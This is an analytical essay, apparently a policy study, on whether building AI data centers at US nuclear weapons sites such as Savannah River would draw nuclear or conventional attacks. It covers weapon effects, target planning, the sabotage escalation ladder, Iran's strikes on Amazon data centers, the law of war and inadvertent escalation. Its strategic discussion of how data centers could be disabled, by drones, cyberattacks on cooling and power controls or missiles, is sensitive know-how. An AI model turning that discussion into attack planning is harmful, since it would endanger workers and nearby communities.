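Savannah River has three 115-kilovolt lines, and a strike on the tritium buildings would probably cut any that run nearby. The data center's own generators would make it less dependent on those lines, but they would still need fuel from outside the site while they ran on natural gas.

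A large attack might also begin with a few nuclear explosions high above the United States. OTA noted that a nuclear weapon detonated more than about 19 miles up would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics, over hundreds or thousands of miles. The pulse could burn out some components and cause power grids to shut down automatically. Data centers across the country could lose power in the opening minutes, even if they were not targeted.

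Fire could reach a building that survived the blast. NRDC estimated that mass fires were likely within 4.5 kilometers (2.8 miles) of a 100-kiloton explosion. A larger warhead would start fires farther out, and much of the land between the working areas is wooded. OTA found no good basis for estimating how likely a mass fire was, even in a city.

Fallout depends mainly on the height of the explosion. NRDC calculated that the air bursts it modeled over the Russian plants would produce no local fallout. A surface burst would throw up radioactive soil, which could fall on the data center depending on the wind. The chips could probably tolerate the radiation better than the staff could. By OTA's figures, the radiation would drop to a tenth of its early strength after seven hours and to a thousandth after two weeks.

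OTA's example of a surface burst on Detroit gives an idea of the delay. In the excerpt on Atomic Archive, cleanup crews could not begin restoring flights at a contaminated airport for at least two weeks. Two other airports, far outside the blast area, could reopen as soon as the regional grid had power again. A data center five miles from the explosion could face either delay, depending on the wind.

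The wait could be much longer once Savannah River has a power reactor. OTA thought that destroying a reactor would take an accurate surface burst. On the first day, the fallout would not be much more intense than fallout from the weapon alone, but it would last considerably longer, and survivors might have to evacuate or stay in shelters for months.

These effects, added to the blast figures, strengthen the "little changes" argument. An attacker that only wanted the computers off for the first weeks of a nuclear war might not have to target them. But to keep the United States from using those chips after the war, it would have to destroy the building.

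### Could the compute give a rival a new occasion?

A data center could change a nuclear attack plan by moving the site up the target list for a large attack, or by bringing the site into a *limited nuclear option*, a plan to use one or a few nuclear weapons in the hope that the war stops there.

A target's priority depends partly on how soon an attacker needs to destroy it. NRDC assumed that US planners would want to hit Russian silos before the missiles left them, but saw no such urgency about warhead storage sites. Weapons plants are even less urgent. But if US forces relied on the Savannah River data center for intelligence or targeting during a war, an attacker might want to destroy it in the first hour.

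Civilian equipment can end up on a nuclear target list. NRDC concluded that the US plan probably covered all 44 of the Russian satellite ground stations it had identified. It reasoned that Russia's military and commercial communications probably still shared sites, and that the Russian government would fall back on civilian systems in a crisis. A Russian or Chinese planner could make the same argument about a commercial data center that also did work for the Pentagon.

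So far there is only modest evidence that this applies to Savannah River. NNSA invited projects mainly for commercial AI work. It has separately asked companies, under the department's Genesis program, how advanced AI could help with nuclear weapons development, but that request was not about the Amentum project. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the energy secretary may designate AI data centers at department sites as "critical defense facilities". The label concerns protecting their electricity supply, though a foreign planner could easily read more into it.

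The case for including the data center in a limited option is weaker, although few people live near it, which such a plan might require. NRDC found that a rule against hitting places with more than 10,000 people within five kilometers would still allow strikes on 97 of the 175 Russian communications targets it considered. A data center in the middle of a large federal reservation could easily pass the same test.

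A rival could disable a data center by conventional means, without being the first to use a nuclear weapon. A typical steel-frame building loses its walls at about 3 psi of blast pressure, while the hardest Russian silos could withstand 10,000 psi or more, by the US estimates that NRDC used.

The location is another reason to leave this data center out of an attack plan. A country trying to keep a nuclear war limited would not want US leaders to think it was attacking the whole US arsenal. A nuclear explosion next to the US tritium supply could easily give them that impression, so a data center elsewhere would be a better target.

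The military gain from destroying this data center would also be small. Most of the country's compute would be elsewhere, so the strike would not settle a contest over AI. The gain could be larger if the country's most important model were being trained there and could not be moved, but no one has announced such a plan.

For now, the data center probably creates no new occasion for a nuclear strike. That depends on what the computers are used for, which the government and its tenants could change much faster than the data center's location.

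### Russia and China

Russia has enough warheads to cover an extra target. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group whose counts are widely used, estimated in 2025 that Russia's military had about 4,300 nuclear warheads, with about 1,700 deployed on long-range missiles and at bomber bases. If Russia assigned the same share of its deployed warheads to the US weapons complex as NRDC's model assigned to Russia's, it would use nearly 40, so adding one for a data center would make little difference.

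New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, made it slightly harder to add targets because it limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, though it counted each bomber as carrying only one. Russia stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, and no replacement appears to be in force.

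Under a treaty cap on deployed warheads, Russia would have to take a warhead from another target to assign it to a data center. Without a cap, it can move warheads from storage onto missiles that have room for more, which makes it easier to cover both new targets, including data centers, and the old weapons sites. The treaty's end therefore weakens the claim that planners would not add a warhead for a data center, but strengthens the claim that they would hit Savannah River even without one there.

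The same group estimated China's stockpile at about 600 warheads in 2025, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China was never a party to New START. Many of its warheads are for missiles that cannot reach South Carolina, and it has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

If the United States struck first and China could land 100 warheads in reply, China would have little reason to use one on the tritium plant at Savannah River. It would probably care more about cities, military bases and command centers. The assumption that a rival would hit the site even without a data center is therefore much weaker for China than for Russia.

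This makes a data center more likely to change China's plans. If Chinese leaders thought that American AI was the main threat to their country, they might target Savannah River for its compute when they would otherwise have ignored it. They would still have to rank a one-gigawatt data center above a major base or city, which seems unlikely with China's current arsenal. If China had 1,000 warheads or more, it could more easily spare one for the site.

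### Where the weapons work has stopped

The shorter distances at the former sites support the "little changes" argument much better. The Paducah and Portsmouth reservations are each less than six square miles. Akers (2025), in *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors*, put the land on offer at Paducah at up to 700 acres, all within a few miles of the old plant. A 100-kiloton air burst over the plant would probably wreck a data center on the reservation, and an 800-kiloton burst almost certainly would.

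But a rival has little reason left to bomb either plant. In a large war, it would probably strike the weapons work at Savannah River, though the strike could easily miss the data center.

In its model, NRDC targeted some closed buildings, including plutonium production reactors at Ozersk that had shut down. But Ozersk was also making tritium and warhead parts, so it had plenty of other targets. Angarsk, a uranium enrichment site to which NRDC assigned one warhead, is a closer match for the Portsmouth plant in Ohio and the Paducah plant in Kentucky. But NRDC still listed enrichment as Angarsk's function, and the two US plants no longer enrich uranium.

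The compute could give a rival a new reason to strike. The Department of Energy has advertised the Paducah project as a way to support "new federal strategic and national defense initiatives", according to a summary published alongside NNSA's request. A planner who targeted either site for its compute would add warheads because of the data center, contrary to the argument that a data center would not add any.

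An attack on Portsmouth could require several warheads, because SB Energy's private land alone is larger than the area that one 100-kiloton warhead would severely damage. A single 800-kiloton warhead might be enough if the buildings were close together.

The argument for Portsmouth is more defensible if it rests on the size of the computing campus. In the widest attacks that OTA's appendix describes, planners aimed to damage 70 to 90 percent of the manufacturing value of the economic targets they attacked. A Russian attack on that scale today would probably include a campus this large, even if it stood in a county without an old uranium plant.

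## Why would a rival strike the compute without nuclear weapons?

A large data center is fragile and hard to hide, so a country would not need a nuclear weapon to shut one down. A few missiles, a truckload of drones or malicious code in a power plant's controls might be enough. It is harder to see why a government would risk attacking the United States to do it.

A rival might fear that the United States was about to pull permanently ahead in AI. It might already be at war and want to hamper US forces. Or it might want to do economic damage and frighten people. At Savannah River, the computers would share a site with the tritium plant, so the question for each motive is whether wrecking that plant would achieve the same thing.

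### Stopping an American lead

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* for an international halt to the most advanced AI work. He wrote that the countries taking part should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would attack each other's AI projects even without a treaty.

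The concern is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. A country that had it alone might develop weapons that made its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case, and they would have to act before it succeeded.

Hendrycks and his co-authors called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each side expects the others to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterward, but under MAIM the sabotage comes before a rival achieves dominance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compared this sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

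The proposed attacks form an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage, to find out how far the rival project has got
2. Covert sabotage, such as secretly spoiling a model's training
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply
4. Kinetic strikes, meaning physical attacks on the same targets
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

A rival that starts with quieter methods gives the other side a chance to back down, but it may have to escalate because those methods may not work. The main trigger would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design better AI systems without human help.

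*Superintelligence Strategy* advises building large data centers in remote places, following the Cold War principle of "city avoidance", so that an attack on one would not kill the population of a city. Savannah River seems to fit, because it is large and has very few residents. But the principle only addresses distance from people, and the site also has nuclear weapons facilities that a stray missile should not hit. The Intercept, a US news site, compared the spread of American data centers to the missile fields of the Upper Midwest, the "nuclear sponge" that was supposed to draw Soviet warheads away from cities.

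Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence in the desert would alarm rivals and invite an attack. The Energy Secretary has used that name for the department's data center program. A lease to Amentum for commercial computing is very different from a secret government project, but a foreign analyst with satellite pictures and the secretary's speeches might not be sure which one the site was.

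Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments should avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Moving the computers onto a guarded nuclear weapons site could look like one. This is probably the best argument that the site itself would strengthen a rival's motive to strike in peacetime. It is only an inference, though, and there is no public sign that anyone in Beijing or Moscow has drawn it.

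A country worried about superintelligence has a reason to strike data centers that does not apply to weapons production, because destroying the tritium plant would not slow superintelligence's development.

### Would a rival carry out the threat?

One objection to MAIM is that rivals cannot reliably see how close a project is to superintelligence, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains why. AI speeds up AI research gradually, so a country can approach full automation of that research in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Developers cannot predict what their own next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model after training it. MIRI also found the proposal circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody knows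 when to make the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "enough", and no rival has taken down the US power grid. This is limited evidence for deterrence, since rivals have many other reasons not to attack the grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. The analyst David Abecassis has argued that it could take days or weeks.

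Even if the objection about visibility is right, it is no reason to think the risk of escalation is low. A rival that cannot tell how far a project has got might wait too long to attack, but it might also attack too early. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organization RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that this makes conflict more likely. They blamed the race to superintelligence rather than their own proposal, but whatever the cause, the danger is the same for people living near a data center.

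A more serious problem for MAIM is that sabotage may only delay a rival. MIRI pointed to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have affected. MIRI also described war games in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both teams down but didn't stop them.

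A simple calculation gives a sense of how much a strike might achieve. If developers can move their work freely between data centers, losing a fraction *f* of their compute stretches the remaining work by this factor:

1 / (1 − *f*)

A project with nine months of work left would take ten months if it lost a tenth of its compute, and eighteen if it lost half. Savannah River is due to have 1 GW. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, lists planned campuses of 11 GW in Texas and 7.2 GW in Montana. Together with Portsmouth and Paducah, these sites would have 31 GW. If a single project used all of it, an assumption that favors the developers, losing Savannah River would delay nine months of work by about nine days.

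The delay would be much longer if one campus were training the most important model and the developers could not move the work. Portsmouth, with 10 GW planned, is a more plausible place for such training than Savannah River. But a rival would need to know which model was training there, so the visibility problem applies here too.

Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a country would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the threat would still be useful, because the country would have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming methods. This may be true, but it implies that MAIM could produce many attacks without preventing the race.

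In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether the United States or China could get far enough ahead to dominate, since the two were probably only months apart. They also doubted that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks every day. Their reply is convincing for the lowest rungs of the escalation ladder but much less so for missiles, because a missile strike on South Carolina would not be routine for any government.

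IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the claim that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence from the claim that China would then act. Chinese leaders could believe the first and still decide that a war with the United States would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the dangers of an AI race, though they think carefully crafted deterrence might be a workable alternative to racing. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the whole idea as an example of technologists' hype about AI.

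People in Washington have begun to discuss physical strikes. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) records a proposal from September that the US government consider such attacks. Critics called the proposal reckless. It included strikes before China had developed the AI in question, though the think tank told officials to weigh the risk of a general war. This is evidence only of how some Americans think, but Chinese planners can read the proposal and may already have had the same idea.

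Other researchers want to make such attacks pointless. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. Much of this requires not relying too heavily on any single site, which was also the Atomic Energy Commission's reason for building Paducah.

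Espionage and quiet cyber sabotage against important American AI projects seem likely, and some of it has probably started. A missile strike in peacetime seems very unlikely unless a rival's leaders became convinced that the United States was months from permanent dominance and that a strike would prevent it. They would have little reason to believe that striking Savannah River alone would do so.

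### Iran's strikes on Amazon

A rival needs much less reason to strike a data center once a war has begun. Before dawn on March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI. RUSI described it as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure, the shared computing that companies rent to many customers.

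Amazon said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that firefighting caused water damage. Customers across the region lost access to banking, payment and food delivery services. Amazon advised them to move their work to data centers elsewhere. Amazon's data centers in the Emirates were still not working normally on March 11, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an analysis by the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt.

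US and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, according to Moffet and Travers in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers and What That Does* reports that a missile hit another, belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, on March 11. So within two weeks both sides in the war had apparently treated data centers as targets.

On the same day, Tasnim, a news agency close to the Iranian government, published a list of dozens of facilities in the region that it called enemy technology infrastructure, including Microsoft and Google data centers. At the end of the month, Iranian state media announced that Iran would target American technology companies, eighteen by the Modern War Institute's count, including Nvidia, Apple, Meta, Oracle and Palantir. The *Financial Times* reported another drone strike on an Amazon data center in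 Bahrain on April 1. A day later, Iranian media claimed a hit on an Oracle data center in Dubai, a claim the Modern War Institute treats as true.

Analysts disagree about what Iran wanted. Iranian state television reported that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked to identify the data centers' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Klonowska and Schmitt remarked that it is difficult to see how a drone could find that out. There is still no public evidence that US forces were using those buildings. The Pentagon generally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, although a military might want to run AI closer to the fighting to avoid delays.

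RUSI's analysts thought Iran had very probably hit the two data centers in the Emirates on purpose, and very probably without knowing whether they did any military work. They suggested three reasons: to scare off investors and hurt American companies, to affect any military computing there, and to disrupt daily life. Georgia Tech's analyst was more skeptical. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, and those that got through also hit airports and hotels. The data centers were large, fragile and without air defenses of their own, so Iran may have hit them simply because they were easy targets.

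The RUSI explanation seems better for the two sites in the Emirates, since two direct hits on one company's buildings in one morning would be an unlikely coincidence. But the skeptical view is useful for not reading too much strategy into the attacks. It also fits the damage, which was worse for bank customers than for any known military operation.

### What a wartime attacker would gain at these sites

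If Iran wanted to slow down the AI that US forces were using, it probably attacked the wrong country. US forces usually run Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in a secure Amazon cloud that holds secret government data, according to Georgia Tech. Most of that cloud's computers are presumably in the United States, beyond the reach of Iran's drones.

A country that could strike the data centers on the nuclear sites would have better targets elsewhere. The Intercept reported that Microsoft serves the Pentagon from reserved data centers in Des Moines and Northern Virginia, and that Oracle has Pentagon facilities in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. The Savannah River project is mainly commercial and would become a serious military target only if the Pentagon or an intelligence agency moved important work there. Even then, either could keep copies of the data and run the software elsewhere.

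The tritium plant is a poor substitute for this purpose because losing it would matter only in a long war. Even then, the attacker would be trying to weaken the American nuclear arsenal when nobody had used a nuclear weapon, and US leaders could reasonably wonder whether more attacks on the arsenal would follow.

A rival seeking to do economic damage would have more reason to strike the computers than the tritium plant. Investors plan to put more than $100 billion into Paducah, and OpenAI is to be the main tenant at Portsmouth. An attack on either site would cost well-known companies a lot of money and probably shake the stock market. Destroying the tritium plant would cost the government money, but it wouldn't cut off any customers or lower a share price.

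But an attacker who wants to cause economic damage has many other targets, such as Google's data center outside Augusta. US leaders would be less likely to mistake an attack there for a strike on the arsenal.

### When the law allows an attack

The law of war divides objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. A data center is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This two-part test comes from a 1977 treaty that the United States, Israel and Iran never joined, but Just Security's analysis treats it as customary law that binds all three.

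Whether a commercial data center can legally be a target depends mostly on its current or planned use. A company's contract with the Pentagon is not enough, because the building itself has to serve the military. Anthropic used about 500,000 chips at an Amazon data center in Indiana to help build the Claude model that US forces reportedly used against Iran. When The Intercept asked about that data center, Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, said it could be a target if it was currently training a model for military operations, but that earlier training would not count.

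If the attacker is unsure whether a building is a military target, it must treat the building as civilian. This rule is hard to meet for data centers, because one full of military computers looks the same from the outside as one storing personal photos. Even the cloud company may not know what its customers are doing.

Many buildings will do both military and civilian work. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes an entire indivisible building a military objective, and that the attacker need not count harm to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees and would have the attacker weigh that damage against the military gain. Under both views, the attacker must consider harm to people inside and nearby, and foreseeable physical harm from the loss of services, such as patients dying because a hospital's systems fail.

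Klonowska and Schmitt thought there was too little public evidence for a final verdict on Iran's strikes, but Moffet and Travers considered them likely war crimes. Moffet and Travers argued that bombing a mostly civilian data center would risk being indiscriminate even if the center did some military work, because a bomb cannot hit only particular servers.

The tritium plant at Savannah River would almost certainly count as a military objective, but that would not automatically make a data center several miles away one too. Moffet and Travers suggest that a data center can qualify because it stands inside a secure military area, but their example is a center placed close enough to the fighting to help forces there, which is a poor match for a private campus on leased land. The question is more arguable if an attacker treats the whole reservation as a single target. Lawyers disagree about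 how to handle civilian buildings on a military base, and a rival could exploit that disagreement.

Governments also have a duty, where feasible, to keep civilians and civilian property away from military targets. Moffet and Travers compare data centers that mix civilian and military computing to a munitions factory in a residential area. Leasing land near a warhead plant to a commercial developer puts construction crews and technicians closer to a target an enemy may lawfully bomb, even if the data center doesn't mix the two kinds of computing.

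These laws govern conduct during an armed conflict. A peacetime strike of the kind MAIM describes would first have to qualify as an exception to the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. Few governments would accept this argument today, though a frightened one might find it persuasive.

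### The "critical defense facility" label

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that could make the legal position less clear. *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the Energy Secretary to "initiate the process for designating" certain AI data centers as critical defense facilities, "where appropriate". The secretary must therefore start the process but does not have to designate any data centers. The fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (White House, 2025), overstates this by describing an instruction to designate them.

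The order covers data centers "located at or operated in coordination with" Energy Department facilities. At Portsmouth, "operated in coordination with" might cover buildings on SB Energy's private land as well as those on the federal site. The order also allows the secretary to designate only part of a data center, so one hall with government work could be designated without the rest of the campus.

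The department does not appear to have designated any AI data center by early December 2026. When NNSA announced the Savannah River selection in July, it cited the order and the "global AI race" but mentioned no designation. The department may have designated a site without announcing it, since the government has security reasons not to publish a list of such places. As of June, the industry as a whole also lacked federal designation as critical infrastructure, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* argued that data centers had become increasingly attractive targets for everything from espionage to physical attack.

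Under the power law that the order cites, the label applies only to facilities that are critical to national defense and vulnerable to losing power from an outside supplier. A data center with its own generators might not meet the second condition. But under the order, the lines and generators that serve a designated data center would count as defense critical electric infrastructure, whether the generators ran on gas or nuclear fuel.

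A designation would make an attack easier to defend in public. Iran had to assert, without producing evidence, that Amazon's data centers were helping its enemies. A country that bombed a designated data center could quote the US government calling it critical to the nation's defense. The designation would not make the building a lawful target, since that would still depend on what the computers were doing.

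### Who could reach them?

A cyberattack requires the least reach. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have all broken into American networks, and in 2024 US agencies warned that the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon had got into energy and water systems. But gaining access is much easier than destroying thousands of machines. An attacker might have more success attacking the cooling, the gas supply or the power plant's controls, but even then the effect might last only days or weeks.

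Any state that can get a few people and some equipment into the country could carry out a covert attack. In 2025, Ukraine hid drones in trucks and launched them at bombers deep inside Russia. Data centers are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and their pipelines and power lines run for miles. Savannah River's armed guards might stop a raid on the tritium plant, but they would have a harder time stopping small drones launched from a road outside the reservation.

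Few countries could strike these sites with conventional missiles. Russia is the best equipped to do so, with long-range cruise missiles that it can fire from bombers and submarines. Savannah River is well within range of a submarine off the coast, and Paducah and Portsmouth are farther inland but still within reach. China is far less able to strike the eastern United States without nuclear weapons and would probably depend on a few submarines operating far from home. Iran could not strike the sites with the drones it used in the Gulf. The Modern War Institute expects distance to protect data centers in large countries from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks.

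China has the strongest motive because it is America's main competitor in AI, but its easiest option is a cyberattack. Russia has better missiles but a weak AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja think that weakness could make Russia more dangerous, because a country with no hope of catching up, stealing the best models or sabotaging them might prefer outright war. It would have to be very desperate, since the country it attacked would have a large nuclear arsenal and strong reason to retaliate.

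### The computers or the site?

If Amentum built its gigawatt data center across the river in Georgia instead of at Savannah River, a rival would have nearly all the same reasons to attack it. Without the data center, the site would still have the tritium plant that has been there for decades, but a non-nuclear attack on that plant would not slow American AI or bring a quick advantage in battle, and it would do little economic damage.

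Nearly all of a rival's motive to strike comes from the computers. The old plants at Paducah and Portsmouth, where weapons work has stopped, add almost nothing to it.

Savannah River is slightly different because its weapons work could make a commercial project look like a government one and attract government customers who want secure computing close to their other facilities. If NNSA ran warhead simulations in the leased building, attacking the compute would be very close to attacking the arsenal. The lease is still under negotiation, so the Department of Energy could rule out such simulations in writing before construction begins.

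## How could a non-nuclear strike on the compute lead to nuclear use?

A rival that bombed the data center at Savannah River would be targeting the computers and would probably want to keep the conflict non-nuclear. For the strike to lead to nuclear use, someone would have to misunderstand it or respond in a way that caused uncontrolled escalation.

Strategists have studied such sequences, which they call "inadvertent escalation", since at least the early 1980s. They mostly focused on missiles, submarines, radars and command posts, so their conclusions may not apply to a tritium plant.

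### Inadvertent escalation

The political scientist Barry Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, studied NATO's northern flank, where Soviet missile submarines shared the seas with ordinary warships. He warned that a major conventional war could push leaders toward decisions they did not intend or want. In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) described this as something that naturally accompanies conventional fighting, rather than a mindless accident or a deliberate choice. For example, a navy hunting enemy attack submarines may also sink some that carry nuclear missiles, and the country losing them cannot tell whether the attacker meant to sink them. Posen's argument applies only to a large conventional war in which ordinary operations wear down one side's nuclear forces.

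Caitlin Talmadge applied the idea to a war between the United States and China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). In *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* (2021), her testimony to a congressional commission, she explained "conventional counterforce", the use of conventional weapons to degrade, destroy or endanger parts of a nuclear arsenal. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly switch quickly between conventional and nuclear warheads, so if US forces bombed its launchers to protect their ships, they would also be destroying nuclear launchers. Talmadge thought Chinese leaders might tolerate any one such loss, but could conclude from several losses that Washington was trying to destroy the whole arsenal.

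Talmadge's argument requires that the attacks reach something the nuclear force depends on, and that the target's leaders lose confidence in the attacker's restraint. Leveringhaus (2017), in *Article Review 85*, thought Talmadge had worked out the first condition much better than the second. Talmadge could show in detail which Chinese weapons were exposed, but had little evidence of how China's current leaders would interpret losing them. Any forecast of how a US president would react to an attack on South Carolina would also rest on little evidence.

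James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has also considered attacks on the United States. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, set out three ways in which entanglement could cause escalation:

- *Crisis instability*: a country fears that it is about to lose its nuclear weapons, so it disperses them, threatens to use them or even fires some.
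- *Misinterpreted warning*: a country takes a non-nuclear attack for preparation for a nuclear one.
- *The damage-limitation window*: a country fears that if it waits, it will lose the ability to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy fires them.

Acton and his co-authors did not expect Washington to worry much about losing its nuclear weapons, because neither China nor Russia could disarm it. They were more concerned about the other two mechanisms for the United States. Both require attacks on command, communication and intelligence systems that serve nuclear and conventional operations alike, such as satellites that detect missile launches.

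Other analysts think the danger is overstated. In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, because leaders whose nuclear weapons are under threat nearly always have other options. They looked at the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and found no case in which entanglement had led anyone to choose nuclear escalation.

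Nuclear-armed countries have rarely fought each other, so this record is limited. But the logical objection is strong for an attack on the United States. It keeps missile submarines hidden at sea and could retaliate even after losing much of its arsenal, so it would have no need to rush.

### How long could the arsenal manage without the tritium plant?

If the United States lost its early-warning satellites, its leaders would have minutes or hours to decide what the loss meant. If it lost the tritium plant, they would have far longer. Tritium has a half-life of about 12.3 years, so the share of a stock that remains after *t* years without resupply is:

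(1/2)^(*t* / 12.3)

After one year the share is 0.945, a loss of about 5.5 percent.

| Time without resupply | Tritium lost |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.0003% |
| 1 day | 0.015% |
| 1 month | 0.5% |
| 1 year | 5.5% |
| 5 years | 25% |
| 12.3 years | 50% |

These figures are for the stock as a whole, but some warheads would run short sooner than others because crews replace their tritium containers on a staggered schedule. If crews replaced each container every ten years, for example, a tenth of the warheads would pass their replacement dates in the first year after an attack. Those warheads would not all stop working immediately, because designers leave a margin, though its size is secret. The government could also use any containers that were already filled for the most important weapons first.

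The site's other weapons work is even less urgent. The plutonium processing plant is not due until the mid-2030s, and the plutonium cores already in US warheads should last for decades.

Leveringhaus says Talmadge's list of targets includes nuclear weapon components, so a tritium plant arguably fits the wording of her theory. But the theory's mechanism would not apply, because a president who had just lost the plant would still have every submarine, missile and bomber that was ready the day before. If the president took a month to decide on a response, the arsenal would lose about half a percent of its tritium to decay.

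So "use it or lose it" does not apply to Savannah River. The damage-limitation window does not apply either, unless the data center itself does military work. But officials can misread an attack or overreact to it in several ways, however much tritium they have left.

### An incoming missile that looks nuclear

Suppose Russia fired a few conventional cruise missiles at the data center from a submarine 200 miles off the coast. At about 550 miles an hour, they would take roughly half an hour to arrive. US officials would probably have much less time to respond, because cruise missiles fly low and radar might pick them up only in the last few minutes, if at all. If radar did detect them, officials would see a few objects heading inland that could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

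In *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton (2020) writes that the choice at that point is essentially between doing nothing and launching a nuclear response before impact. He thought a nuclear response was probably unlikely, partly because responding so quickly is technically difficult. Optimists argue that a small attack would not endanger the target's deterrent, so its leaders would have no rational reason to fire before finding out what the attack was. Pessimists reply that leaders might take a small attack for the start of a large one, and that even a low chance of nuclear war is too high.

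For Savannah River, the better argument is that a non-nuclear strike would not lead to nuclear use. A few cruise missiles flying toward South Carolina could not destroy US submarines at sea, so the US could still retaliate after they hit. If the US mistook the missiles for nuclear-armed ones, it would learn otherwise on impact, when the satellites it uses to detect nuclear explosions would not see a nuclear flash.

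A long-range ballistic missile would be more dangerous. Satellites would detect the launch almost at once, but officials could spend up to half an hour not knowing what the missile carried. They would have good reason to fear a nuclear attack, because nearly all missiles that can fly that far have been built for nuclear warheads. A rival that wanted to avoid a nuclear war would be foolish to use such a missile. Drones launched from a truck or a cyberattack would not cause this confusion.

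If the missile were Chinese, China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first could in principle reassure US officials somewhat. The Chinese government repeated the promise in a November 2025 policy paper, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026). But Acton and his co-authors noted that foreign officials and experts are more skeptical of the promise than Chinese analysts are, and a US president with five minutes to decide would probably not rely on it.

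Acton worries more about the period before anyone fires. Russian attack submarines carry both nuclear and conventional cruise missiles, and one could stay off the Atlantic coast for weeks. That would give US leaders time for steps short of nuclear use, such as raising the alert level of their own forces or sinking the submarine, and they would be more likely to take one of those.

Leaders also tend to assume that an ambiguous weapon is nuclear. During the Cuban missile crisis, US officials assumed, with little direct evidence, that two types of Soviet aircraft in Cuba carried nuclear weapons. In 1973, US officials wrongly believed that Soviet warheads were on their way to Egypt, which helped trigger a US nuclear alert and perhaps a Soviet one.

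Neither alert led to nuclear use. A submarine off the coast would cause the same worry whether it had come for a data center or a naval base, so the tritium plant adds little to this danger.

### An attack on the computers that looks like an attack on the arsenal

The White House might first hear that explosions had hit the Savannah River Site. An official who knew the weapons program would suspect an attack on the tritium supply. The official might also think the attacker was preparing for a long war or a nuclear one, because the site would otherwise seem an odd target.

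Staff at the tritium plant could correct the mistake within minutes by reporting that their buildings were intact, though this might take longer if the attack cut the power or phone lines. Within hours, pictures from aircraft or satellites should show which buildings had burned.

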